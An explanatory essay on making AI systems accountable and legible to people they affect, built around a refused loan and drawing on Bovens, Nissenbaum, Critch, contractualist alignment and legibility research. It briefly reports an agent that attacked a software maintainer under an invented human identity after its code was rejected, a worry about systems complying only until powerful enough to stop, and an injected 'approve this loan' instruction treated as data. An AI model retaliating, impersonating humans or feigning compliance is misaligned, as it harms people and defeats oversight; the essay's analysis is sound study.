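# Making AI systems accountable to the people they affect: legible outputs as a design goal

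## What accountability means, and to whom an AI system could owe it

Accountability is a relation between two parties. One has to explain its conduct, and the other can question the explanation, judge it and ensure that consequences follow. Ministers are accountable in this way to parliaments, and doctors to disciplinary tribunals. Banks, employers, courts and public agencies now hand parts of their decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and it is often unclear who has to explain those decisions, or to whom.

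Some researchers propose building and training AI systems so that the people affected by their outputs can understand, check and challenge those outputs. This proposal relies on the concepts of legibility and accountability. An output is legible if its intended reader can follow it and would notice if it were wrong. Accountability is harder to define. Lechterman (2021) complained in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that hardly any two writers on AI mean the same thing by it. Some use it almost as a synonym for moral justifiability, while others require only that somebody can trace what a system did.

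### An actor, a forum and three stages

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they owned, and his agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. Today the word mostly refers to authorities answering to citizens, rather than subjects answering to a king. It has gained so many good associations that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, likened it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Writing about the European Union in 2007, he wanted a definition narrow enough to determine whether a given official is accountable. Under his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Most writers on AI accountability now start from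 this definition or a similar one.

A refused loan shows how the parts of accountability work. Suppose a self-employed courier applies to her bank for a loan to replace her van. The bank feeds her details into a credit-scoring model it bought from a software company. Her score falls below the bank's threshold, and a loan officer tells her she has been turned down.

The first stage is information, in which the bank has to tell her what it did with her application and why it thinks that was right. A leaflet on how the bank uses AI would not count, because Bovens requires the account to go to a particular forum rather than to the public at large. The actor must also be obliged to give it.

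Discussion comes next. The courier learns that a drop in income lowered her score, and she replies that she was recovering from an operation for four months and has worked full time since. A scoring model can't respond to that explanation. APA Blog's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) uses a loan application to argue that a computer can process only the kinds of data it has inputs for, so a new kind of consideration cannot enter its decision. A language model could at least read her letter, but whether the letter changes anything depends on what the bank has connected the model to. At most banks, a person presumably has to listen to her explanation.

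In the third stage the forum judges, and consequences may follow. A manager might overturn the refusal, or a court might award damages. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, since that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" in his definition. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, yet they often obtain redress, and the pressure may come from a third body such as a parliament.

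The courier alone is a weak forum because she can ask and argue but cannot impose consequences, so her position depends on who backs her. Bovens has the same worry about the panels of clients and citizens through which public agencies report to their stakeholders. He writes that it remains an open question how many of these panels are full accountability mechanisms, because they often lack the power to judge and to sanction.

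Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the three parts of accountability to AI and illustrates them with Magna Carta. Under Clause 61, the barons of England were to elect twenty-five barons, any four of whom could take a grievance to the king and demand redress. The twenty-five had armed force behind them. Kun represents the process as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. Someone delegates a task to an AI system, the forum asks for an explanation and receives a response, the parties debate, and the forum judges. The forum may ask for more information before it makes a final judgment and imposes a sanction. Kun observes that work on AI concentrates on the request and the response and often skips the debate.

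Kun's last state is an update to the system, which discussions of accountability usually leave out. He includes it because he sees punishment as a means to better conduct in future. A manager's apology and a loan would resolve the courier's case, but only a change in how the model treats gaps in income would help the next applicant who has been ill.

### Responsibility, liability, transparency and alignment

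Four other words are used alongside accountability. The bank example can show how they differ from it, because each could be fully present at the bank without anyone being answerable to anyone else.

Responsibility concerns who brought something about and deserves the praise or blame. If the head of lending set the threshold carelessly high, she is responsible for the courier being refused even if no one ever finds out, but she will never have to account for it if no one can ask. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. Lechterman reports a prominent view that they cannot. Writers on computing tend to disagree, holding that people may have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did. Their view fits AI better because a model can do damage that nobody intended or foresaw but that somebody should still explain.

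Liability is a duty to compensate. If the bank paid a fixed sum from an insurance fund to every applicant its model wrongly turned down, it could meet its liability without giving any of them reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often conflate liability with responsibility, and authors do use the terms differently. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats liability as a sub-concept of accountability, while Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, separate answering for a harm, which is accountability, from paying for it, which is liability. Their distinction serves the courier better, because she would not learn from compensation alone what to put right before she applies again.

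A bank could be transparent without being accountable if it published its model's entire code but refused to take questions. Bovens treats openness as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because openness need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Publishing code may not even inform people. Lechterman notes that when Reddit released the code of its content-moderation algorithm, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

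AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system's behaviour matches the intentions or values of the people it should serve. A perfectly aligned credit-scoring model would approve loans for everyone who can repay and for nobody who can't, but it could do so without explaining any decision. Bovens, though not writing about AI, makes the same distinction between accountability and control, since orders, incentives and laws can all steer conduct without anyone having to explain it. Better alignment would reduce the number of people with a grievance, but it would not help those who still have one, or those who wrongly believe they do and could learn otherwise.

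### Four roles, and the edge of "stakeholder"

The software company that trained the scoring model is its developer. The bank is the deployer because it uses the model for lending. The loan officer who reads the score is the user. The courier is the affected person, who never uses the system and may not know it exists.

Discussions of AI often treat the last two roles as one. Kun opens his chapter by asking for AI that is accountable to those it affects, then states his goal as the protection of users. This slip is harmless with a chatbot, since the person who types the question is usually the one who takes the bad advice, but it matters a great deal in lending. Kun criticises Hoffman and Beato, who would let developers release AI without prior permission and rely on dissatisfied customers to leave. He compares this to a king who tells his barons to move out of England if they think he plunders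 too much. The courier is worse placed than the barons, because the software company's customer is the bank, not her. The bank may be content with a model that turns away too many good applicants as long as it also turns away the bad ones.

An organisation that deploys an AI system may be unable to explain its decisions to the people they affect, as a case from Texas shows. The Houston Independent School District used a proprietary algorithm to score teachers based on their pupils' growth on standardised tests, and it used the scores in decisions on dismissal and merit pay. The teachers could not find out how the software had reached its scores and, according to Kun, neither could the district. About a decade passed before the teachers won in court and the district stopped using the algorithm.

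An organisation can also be more accountable to one party than to another. Lechterman gives an example from political science, in which the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. The Bank's defenders and critics talk past each other because neither side says which relationship it means. Anyone asking whether an AI system is accountable likewise needs to specify to whom.

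"Stakeholder" is broader than any of the four roles and covers everyone with a legitimate interest in what a system does, but it is hard to decide which interests are legitimate. Cooper and colleagues offer a workable test. They argue that someone harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always belongs in the forum, and that those who speak for that person, such as lawyers or advocacy groups, may belong there too.

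The courier's neighbour has never asked for a loan, but if the model marks down everyone in their postcode, he already carries a higher risk of refusal. Cooper and colleagues leave open whether an account is owed to the whole population that bears such a risk or only to the member who eventually suffers the harm. It seems reasonable that the neighbour should learn how the bank uses postcodes, but not see the courier's file. If her refusal affects him only because he still has to see her old van outside his window, nobody owes him an account of it.

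A rival bank may lose business because the model works well, but fair competition is not faulty conduct, so the test excludes the rival. It would include the rival if the bank using the model had trained it on records taken unlawfully from the rival. Competitors also have their own reasons for wanting to see how a model works, and Kun lists intellectual property among the interests that disclosure can conflict with.

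Accountability is hardest to apply to future people. Developers can train later models on records of today's refusals, so a child who is now six may face the same pattern as an adult. She has a real interest in these decisions, but she cannot ask questions, reply or impose consequences, and all three of Bovens's stages need a forum that exists. A regulator or a campaign group could act as the forum on her behalf. Bovens also regards accountability as inherently retrospective, and classes what happens beforehand as consultation or participation. By his definition, much of what an AI developer owes to later generations would not count as accountability.

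Making an organisation answer to more forums has a drawback, because each forum judges it by different criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes.

### Four barriers, and what machine learning adds to them

Even when everyone agrees on the actor and the forum, the actor may never give an account. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerized society. In 2022 she, Cooper and other co-authors revisited those barriers to examine what had changed with machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

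She called the first barrier "many hands". No one person makes all the decisions at the companies that produce software. Separate groups of engineers write its parts, and it relies on other software and on hardware that can also fail. Machine learning involves still more people. Somebody turns a goal such as "lend wisely" into a prediction task, somebody else picks the data, and others choose a type of model, train many versions and keep the one that scores best. Another group monitors it in use. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model trained by many people at a large company. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing a harm through all this a hard but solvable technical problem. However, the people involved may not want to be traced. One developer quoted in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) disclaimed accountability for what happens to a system later because "it's not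 under our control".

Bovens describes a way round this barrier that predates machine learning. A forum can treat the organisation as the actor and leave it to decide internally who was responsible. The courier doesn't need to know which engineer chose the training data if the bank has to answer for the result.

"Bugs" were the second barrier. The software industry treated errors as natural hazards of any large program, and therefore as nobody's fault. In 1996 that could be dismissed as an excuse, but it is harder to dismiss now because statistical models inherently make errors. Practitioners even distrust a model with perfect accuracy, suspecting that it has merely fitted its training data. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an accuracy of 94 per cent, whose makers can say of any missed tumour that they expected some misclassifications. The bank could say the same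 about refusing the courier. That would be true, and it would explain why such refusals happen in general, but it would not justify hers.

The third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but has no intentions. Calling systems "intelligent" makes this mistake more tempting, and mathematics makes it look respectable. When critics found bias in a risk-assessment tool from the company Northpointe, the company pointed out that different formal definitions of fairness are incompatible. Developers can also blame randomness, since changing the order of the training examples is enough to alter how well a tumour-detection model performs. Cooper and colleagues note that a developer can alternate between the second barrier and the third. If a forum does not accept that the model is performing within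 its guaranteed error rate, the developer can call the single decision a bug, and if the forum rejects that too, the developer can go back to saying that the model is performing to specification.

The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong property rights in software but disclaim the harm it does, typically in terms of service that users click through. Machine learning vendors have also cited trade secrecy to keep independent auditors out, and makers of physical systems have blamed the human operator, as happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot. For harms that many people contributed to, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which makes the party best placed to prevent a harm pay for it without proof of fault. By their own distinction, this provides compensation but doesn't require the company to explain itself, though a company that pays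 for every error has a reason to find out what causes them.

None of the four barriers is inevitable. Many computer scientists, for example, treated discrimination as a fault that modellers ought to correct, though they could have dismissed it as a bug or a property of the mathematics.

### Whether the machine itself can be the actor

So far the accountable actor has been a person or an organisation. There is a short argument that an AI system cannot be one, although phrases such as "accountable AI" suggest that it could. Accountability requires that the actor may face consequences; according to Kun, there is no accountability without a sanction. A consequence has to be something the actor can suffer, or at least take into account. But nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, and it feels no remorse, as Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame*. An AI system therefore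 cannot be an accountable actor, whatever it can say about its own outputs.

One could reject the first premise. Bovens acknowledges that some scholars would accept reporting, justifying and debating as enough for accountability, without possible consequences. But this makes accountability much weaker, because a bank that must talk to the courier but can't lose anything as a result has little reason to listen.

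The main disagreement is over the second premise. Lechterman reports an early reply by Floridi and Sanders, who held that AI lacks the intentions that blame requires but can still be accountable, because people can modify or delete it. Whether this reply succeeds depends largely on whether modifying an AI system counts as a sanction. Fines work on banks partly because banks anticipate them and adjust beforehand, as Bovens says public officials do when they foresee a forum's verdict. Nothing suggests that a credit-scoring model foresees anything, so retraining it is more like replacing a worn brake than fining a bank. Kun, who cares mainly about future conduct, allows that an update may sometimes be part of a sanction but treats the two as separate states.

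In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) set aside what an AI system is and ask which obligations it would be useful to attach to it. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim when the owner is out of reach, without assuming that the ship has feelings. A court might similarly seize the operating funds of an AI agent that has outlived its owner, or "arrest" its software, which would give an injured party something to recover from. The comparison is weaker for software because a program can be copied, while a ship is in only one place at a time. The remedy is also meant for systems without an owner, whereas in the courier's case the bank is easy to find.

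For cases like hers, the better reply is that the machine was never the actor. In Kun's account of accountable AI, the forum questions a responsible party about the system. That party answers and bears the consequences, and the system matters because it supplies what the party needs to answer. Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it moves the duty from people to technology. Kun's example of success is a 2020 audit of pymetrics, which screened job candidates by algorithm for client firms. The auditors asked, among other things, whether the company correctly tested its models against the four-fifths rule, a United States guideline under which there is harm if employers hire one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for the group with the highest hiring rate. Company staff helped the auditors with the code, and the company had thirty days to address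 any adverse finding before it became public. The company passed the audit. The case is a rather weak model of accountability to affected people, because the only sanction was publication, Kun's own diagram greys out the debate, and the auditors acted as the forum while the rejected candidates had no part in it.

This reply needs an organisation that someone can identify. Nguyen and colleagues think that some arrangements have none. From a review of 15 papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals, they derived twenty conditions under which there is nobody to hold accountable, and they found seventeen of them in OpenClaw, an open-source system for running autonomous agents. In the incident they examine, an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer who maintained a shared software project, after the agent's proposed change to the code was rejected. The agent used an invented human identity, and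 its operator remained unidentifiable. They chose the case because it was striking, so it is weak evidence of how common such arrangements are. Their claim that no effort could produce accountability also holds only while the arrangement stays as it is, and a rule that every agent must carry the name of a registered operator would change it.

Another reply uses "accountable" in a different sense. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes the mechanism described above from accountability as a virtue, a willingness to act transparently and fairly. Lechterman extends the virtue to AI systems that reliably take in oversight from those concerned and correct their failures. Developers can train for something like that, but not for a relation with a court. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) counters that such a system would only imitate the virtue. A recording played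 in a courtroom may contain the same words as a witness's testimony, but only the witness is subject to the norms of testifying. The courier can perhaps set that question aside, since she needs correct answers and lasting corrections. The paper also claims that the imitation breaks down in new situations, under adversarial pressure and where objectives conflict. That claim needs testing, and it concerns her more directly because people tend to need an account in those conditions.

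Accountability as a virtue has a weakness that better training would not remove. Bovens found no general agreement on what it demands, and a disposition to answer does not create an obligation that anyone can enforce. A scoring system might explain every refusal clearly and revise its output whenever someone showed it an error. The courier would still have no van and no answer if the bank gave her no way to reach the system, or told its loan officers to ignore the revisions.

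## Proposals to build accountability to stakeholders into AI systems

Some researchers want technical work that would make it harder for companies to claim they cannot answer for their systems. Others want developers to train systems to act on standards that the people affected could accept.

### Research that makes a demand feasible

Some of the people who argue for technical work are worried about human extinction. Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) grades ten fields of AI research by how much they might help with "existential safety", which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or something morally as bad.

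Critch defines accountability research as work that aims to make it easier to hold people or institutions accountable for the effects of machine-learning systems. It depends on transparency and explainability, because a forum has to find out how a mistake happened before it can judge anyone for it. But Critch does not think the two amount to accountability. The table gives his scores out of ten for accountability and four other fields.

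| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Preference learning (teaching machines what people want) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

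Accountability and interpretability share the highest score for helpfulness, but accountability scores lowest of all ten fields for educational value because there was so little technical work to learn from. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, so their value depends on the reasoning behind them.

Critch's reasoning is mostly about politics. He uses "governance demand" for social and political pressure on companies to make their technology produce or avoid some effect on society, such as the demand for fair AI. A demand seldom becomes law or a professional standard if it looks technically impossible. When the methods for meeting it are ten years of research away, large companies can, deliberately or not, keep up the story that nobody could meet it. That story is harder to keep up when the methods are one year away, and harder still when they exist. Computer scientists can therefore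 help by guessing which demands are coming and publishing solutions early, which Critch calls legitimising a demand. He warns them not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, since people would then stop believing such claims.

Suppose a parliament wants every lender to tell refused applicants what change in their circumstances would have got them the loan. If nobody knows how to work that out for the kind of model the banks use, the banks can say that compliance is impossible. Once somebody publishes a working method, the banks have to argue about its cost instead, and parliaments are used to debating costs.

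The demand for accountability that Critch describes concerns AI companies even more than their products. He wrote that in 2020 a company could develop a dangerous AI system in a private laboratory under virtually no public rules. A pharmaceutical company, by contrast, needs certification before it may create a synthetic virus, and must then follow standard safety protocols and submit to outside audits. Nobody would let it make up its own rules just because it did not plan to release the virus. Critch welcomed the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a start, but pointed out that rules about data leave a large gap, since AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength without any human data.

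It is less clear how technical research on accountability would lead to rules for companies. Critch hopes that researchers who become uncomfortable with opaque products will also become uncomfortable with opaque companies. This is a guess about psychology, and he presents it as the optimistic case. Even if it is wrong, he expects automated accountability methods to be useful in a world with many AI agents, where events may move too fast for people to monitor.

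Making a demand feasible helps only if the demand is a good one. A disclosure rule drafted by the largest banks, for example, might drive out a small lender that would have read the courier's letter. Daniel Filan raised this general problem in the comments on Critch's post. Filan pointed out that established companies can capture a regulator and obtain rules that are lenient towards them and strict towards newcomers. Other rules come from people who know little about an activity and have no interest in allowing its legitimate forms. Critch replied that he valued the European data law because it began a process in which governments have a say in what technology companies build. He agreed that researchers should serve only legitimate demands, but his argument gives them no way to tell which demands are legitimate.

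### Whether loyal assistants would be enough

Most alignment research tries to get one AI system to do what one person or organisation wants. Critch thinks this contributes little to existential safety beyond its educational value, and that it brings powerful systems into use sooner, which leaves less time to agree on treaties about them. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, argued at length against Critch's view that technical work on settings with many people and many AI systems matters more than alignment, but he did not discuss Critch's score for accountability.

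Christiano argued that if researchers could align one AI system with one person, there would be obvious ways to handle cases involving more people or more systems. An organisation could use aligned AI much as an individual would, so people could go on forming firms and governments. AI systems that represent individuals could also deal with one another in markets and democracies. Critch had warned that society might become too complicated for people to follow or hold to account. Christiano answered that an AI system could help people understand and influence their society, and that building such a system is an ordinary alignment problem. He agreed that institutions need to improve and ranked improving them among the most important things anyone can do. But he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it, and he wanted to know which of the remaining risks technical research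 could reduce.

Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency would not automatically make society healthier, and might speed it towards a destructive outcome. He wrote that a system also has to fit into the society around it, which requires it to be "transparent, legibly beneficial, and legibly fair". He thinks people will otherwise fight over what the system is doing and whether it treats them fairly, and that such fights raise the risk of catastrophe. He conceded that an extremely well-aligned AI might redesign itself to be legible for its users' sake, but he preferred to build legible systems from the start.

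Christiano's approach would presumably give the courier an AI assistant of her own, which could collect her medical letters and write to the bank at any hour. This would help her a good deal. But even a loyal assistant can do little with a scoring model that returns only a number, so Critch seems right that she also needs the bank's system to be legible. However, in his reply he lists properties that a system should have without explaining how to build one that has them, which leaves Christiano's question about technical research largely open. A law could also compel the bank to disclose its reasons, which is the sort of institutional repair Christiano had in mind.

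### Standards that each stakeholder could accept

Critch wants systems to be legibly fair, but he does not say what fairness requires of a credit model or a chatbot. One answer comes from contractualism, a family of moral and political theories in which the right principles are those that people would agree to under suitable conditions, or that nobody could reasonably reject. Tan Zhi-Xuan, a computer scientist, has applied contractualism to AI since 2022. In *Beyond Preference Alignment*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Zhi-Xuan criticises aligning AI with preferences and proposes systems that fill social roles under norms set by consensus.

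Alignment researchers often represent a person's values as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and try to build a system that maximises that function. But a system that did this perfectly for one person could be disastrous for another. A credit model that serves only the bank's interests is a mild example.

Zhi-Xuan's next premise is that an obvious repair, building one system to maximise the sum of everyone's utilities, would face practical and political obstacles and does not match how people use AI. A firm uses one system to forecast its market, a city uses another to balance its energy grid, and a person uses a third to manage a diary at home. A single score also loses the reasons behind people's judgements. OpenAI made its GPT-3 language model less toxic by training a second model to imitate people's rankings of outputs, then using the second model's scores to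 adjust the first. Such a score does not record who would find a text toxic, or that a screenwriter might need a toxic line for a villain.

The third premise is that people will not agree about morality, so they can at most look for a fair way to decide how AI should behave. The fourth is that a fair standard depends on the system's role. An energy grid should be efficient but also treat all citizens equitably. A hiring system should not discriminate, and a personal assistant should protect its user's privacy but refuse to help the user attack other people. When a system exercises authority over people, they should be able to have its decisions explained to them and to contest those decisions.

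Zhi-Xuan concludes that developers should align an AI system with the norms of its role, and that people should set those norms by justifying their claims to one another. The system would then answer to all the overlapping communities it works among, as well as to its owner. Because no set of norms covers every case, the system also has to work out what a norm is for, as people do when they read unstated terms into an incomplete contract.

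The philosophers of AI Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling reach a similar view in *A Matter of Principle* by criticising two of the standards that developers use now, that AI should do what people intend and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both are incomplete, because neither gives a system enough guidance once it works in many domains with several parties. They also think the usual justification for these standards is the wrong kind. Their alternative treats alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Both objections apply to the courier's loan. "Be helpful" does not settle whom to help when she wants a van and the bank wants to avoid a bad debt. And if the bank told her that its model did exactly what the bank intended, that would give her no reason to accept the result.

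The hardest question for contractualist alignment is how a system should learn what people agree on. A commenter on Zhi-Xuan's proposal argued that a system that goes by majorities could learn that 60 per cent of the public is allowed to exploit the other 40 per cent. But the commenter also argued that the system will never learn anything if it requires everyone to agree, because reasonable people keep disagreeing about basic moral questions however long they debate.

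Zhi-Xuan answers that AI systems should mostly propose changes to norms and leave people to enact them. A system could point out that two laws conflict, or suggest how an old rule might extend to a new case. It would ask before acting when it was unsure which norm applied, and it would generally need the consent of the relevant human body before acting on a new rule. This keeps a machine from imposing a majority's prejudice on its own initiative, but people still have to vote on its proposals, and 60 per cent of them can vote to exploit the rest. Zhi-Xuan hopes that free expression and equality between the participants would lead such debates in a good direction. The commenter doubts whether real norms have come from deliberation at all, rather than from the exercise of power.

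Another critic worried that a system might comply only until it was powerful enough to stop. Zhi-Xuan replied that the proposal concerns which goal to give a system, and that ensuring the system adopts it is a separate and important problem. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* examines moralities of duty, including contractualist versions, and argues that AI systems built on them might be dangerous in distinctive ways. It distinguishes a system's moral alignment from its safety and holds that safety should come first.

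Even a system that met every contractualist standard could fail to be accountable in Bovens's sense. The courier might well have accepted the bank's lending rule in an imagined negotiation, but nobody has to tell her what the rule is or listen when she objects to it. Contractualist alignment makes it easy to confuse accountability with moral justifiability, which is the confusion Lechterman complained of. Zhi-Xuan partly avoids it, because the norms for systems that exercise authority include explanation and the right to contest. People affected by systems in other roles would have to rely on the standards being good.

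### A cheaper substitute for asking everyone

Asking everyone whom a decision affects is slow, expensive and often impossible. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI systems instead estimate what those people would agree to, and put more effort into the estimate when more depends on it. The idea comes from research on human moral judgement, which suggests that people usually follow simple rules, but when a rule produces an odd result, they imagine what everyone concerned would say about it.

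The methods differ in how closely they resemble a real negotiation. Bringing people together, as citizens' assemblies do, takes the most resources. "Virtual bargaining", in which a system represents each party's interests and simulates the deal they would strike, takes fewer. A system can also estimate what would happen if everyone acted on a certain rule. Applying a rule that earlier bargaining has produced takes the fewest resources.

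To compare these methods, Levine and colleagues need a measure of a good agreement, and they take one from the economist John Nash. Each party's gain is the difference between how well off it would be under the agreement and how well off it would be without one. The value of the agreement is the product of all the gains:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

Multiplying the gains favours agreements that share them more evenly. Suppose one loan contract would give the bank a gain of 7 and the courier a gain of 1, while another would give each of them 4. The gains add up to 8 in both contracts, but their product is 7 in the first and 16 in the second. A contract that left the courier with no gain would score zero, however much the bank gained.

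The system then subtracts the cost of using each method from its expected product and picks the method with the highest score. If a simple rule leads to the first contract at a cost of 1, it scores 6. If virtual bargaining leads to the second contract at a cost of 4, it scores 12 and is the better choice. It would become the worse choice if its cost rose above 10.

The starting point strongly affects the result. The formula measures gains from the position each party would be in without an agreement, so a courier who can't work without a van gains something from almost any loan, even one on harsh terms. The formula favours equal gains over unequal ones, but it takes the weaker party's lack of alternatives as given. Levine and colleagues mention other ways to define a good agreement, such as one that nobody could reasonably reject, and they think much of their framework would still apply under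 a different definition.

The researchers tested the idea by giving language models moral problems to solve. They used a set of 130 cases to develop the instructions. In these cases, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. In the easy cases, Hank would get less than 20 dollars for something like breaking every window in the house. In the hard cases, he would get more than a million dollars for something like sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn. The researchers labelled the easy cases "respect the rule" and the hard ones "break it", reasoning that a neighbour who could share in a million dollars would agree to having forks stuck in the lawn.

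The main test used 240 cases about AI agents, half of them easy and half hard. In one case, an agent has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. The four models tested were DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Each answered under four sets of instructions: to give only a yes or no, to apply simple rules, to simulate a negotiation, and to choose between rules and negotiation. Under the last set, the model was to negotiate only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate.

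All the models were nearly perfect on the easy cases. Following rules used little text but gave low accuracy on the hard cases. Simulated negotiation was almost always right on both kinds of case but used the most text. Models that could choose a method fell between the two, mostly applying rules to the easy cases and negotiating more often over the hard ones. The instructions to choose a method most helped o4-mini, the smallest model tested.

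This is good evidence that a model can adjust its effort to the difficulty of a case, but weaker evidence that it reaches agreements people would accept, because the researchers decided the correct answers themselves. Breaking the rule was correct in all 120 hard cases and wrong in all 120 easy ones. For simulated negotiation, the researchers also told the models to treat the bargainers' conclusion as the moral answer and to set aside any other ideas about rights. A model that only compared the size of the benefit with the size of the harm would probably have done just as well. Levine and colleagues say that future tests need a wider range of moral conflicts and cases closer to those that agents actually meet. It would also be useful to ask people in the collaborator's position whether they would have consented.

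The collaborator example also shows that virtual bargaining falls well short of accountability. The instructions told the models to assume that every stakeholder was present at the negotiation, even if the story said otherwise. The agent therefore opens the file because it assumes the collaborator would consent, though she has never heard of the request. People also act on assumed consent, as when a neighbour breaks a window to put out a fire, but the neighbour normally tells the owner afterwards. An agent could do the same by sending the collaborator a note of what it opened and why it expected her to agree. She could then correct the assumption, and perhaps stop the agent from making it again.

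Virtual bargaining has an advantage over a bare rule because it instructs the model to list the stakeholders, set out the possible actions and state what each person would accept. If the bank's system produced such a list, the courier could look for her own name and see what the system assumed about her. However, the list might not reflect how the model actually decided.

Levine and colleagues name lending algorithms among the systems that already have to settle conflicts between people's interests. But banks refuse loans every day, so a system that negotiates only over unusual cases with substantial stakes might just apply a rule to the courier. Her operation makes her case unusual, and the system has to detect it before it can decide that her case deserves more thought. A rule may be worst for the applicants whose circumstances the system has no record of.

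So far the method exists mainly as instructions to a model, but the proposal also covers training. Developers could collect examples of good contractualist reasoning, perhaps from philosophers or professional mediators, and train models to reproduce it. They could also have several AI systems debate a case, each representing a different stakeholder, and train models on the results that a human committee accepts. The committee would give the process something closer to a forum, particularly if its members included people like the courier and could demand changes to the system.

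### What developers and governments have written down

These proposals have mostly not been implemented, but developers already train models on written statements of how the models should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a method called Constitutional AI. As Levine and colleagues describe it, a model drafts a response, criticises the draft against a written constitution and revises it. The developer trains the model on the revisions, then rewards it based on further comparisons against the constitution. In a related method called Deliberative Alignment, a model learns to reason about a set of policy guidelines before it answers. Both methods give outsiders a text to read and criticise, but the developer chooses that text, and a contractualist would want to know who else had a say in it.

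The documents also rank the people a model deals with. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 lists three parties whose instructions Claude should weigh, in rough order of trust: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. Claude should consider other people's interests without taking orders from them. If it negotiates on a user's behalf, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent them. OpenAI's published rules for its models put the company's own rules first, then the deployer's instructions and then the user's. By default, instructions in text from elsewhere, such as a document that a user pastes in, have no authority.

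Under either document, if the courier's bank used a language model to read her letter, the letter would count as information rather than instructions. Otherwise, any applicant could write "approve this loan" at the bottom of the page. The courier needs the bank to consider what she wrote and tell her what it made of it, which doesn't require the power to command the model. A ranking of who may give instructions does not settle whether the bank will do this. As operator, the bank could direct the model to write a full reply to every applicant or to return only a score.

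Under Anthropic's constitution, when Claude helps to develop AI systems, it should put heavy weight on keeping both its own work and the models it helps to build legible to humans. This most directly benefits the people supervising the work. A person whose loan application the finished model later rejects benefits only if the supervisors use what they learn to protect her interests.

Governments and companies have begun to set out similar expectations for AI agents, which can act on other systems as well as produce text. In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international scientific exchange on AI safety, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the resulting research priorities. The participants also drew up ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The ninth is legibility, and others include traceable identity, auditability and human oversight.

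These principles depend on one another. If an agent at the bank turned the courier down, a traceable identity would show whose agent it was, and an audit trail would record what it did. But neither would help her much if only an engineer could understand the audit trail.

Developers, deployers, platform providers and open-source projects are each primarily responsible for some of the controls needed to meet the principles, because none of them has control over the whole system. For legibility, it would be sensible for the developer to train the agent to keep a record that people can follow, and for the deployer to decide who reads it and what happens when a reader finds a mistake. But a bank could then have a perfectly legible agent and show its records only to its own staff. Dividing the work also brings back the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to hold any one party responsible.

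The participants describe some of the principles as better established than others. The least settled questions concern groups of agents and the outside tools that agents depend on. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, which may make the supervision harder for the people in charge to understand. The participants acknowledge that an agent could satisfy all ten principles and still contribute to harm that spreads through society to people who had no part in its operation, and they say this risk needs more research.

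## Legible output: what it is and how models are trained to produce it

The bank and the law determine whether the courier gets to see a record of the bank's decision, but her ability to follow it depends partly on how the developer trained the model that wrote it. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI ran an experiment on training models to produce output that people can follow.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares legible output, in which a reader would spot any error, to the written opinions in which courts explain their decisions. A letter that is pleasant and easy to read is not legible in this sense if its fluency leads the reader to miss a mistake.

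Legible output can still be wrong. *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), an essay by a blogger who spot-checks claims in non-fiction books, calls a book legible if a reader can tell which claims its conclusions depend on and how to check them. It points out that something can be "extremely legibly wrong". If the bank writes to the courier that it refused her because she earned 9,000 pounds last year, and her tax return shows 14,000, she can see exactly which figure is wrong.

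### Legibility, explainability, interpretability and auditability

Explainability means that someone can give an account of how a system reached its output, whether or not the output is correct. Interpretability applies to the system as a whole and means that a person can follow how it works. Auditability means that outside examiners can get at the system's records and test its behaviour. People often use these terms interchangeably with legibility, but a bank's system could have any one of the four properties without the other three.

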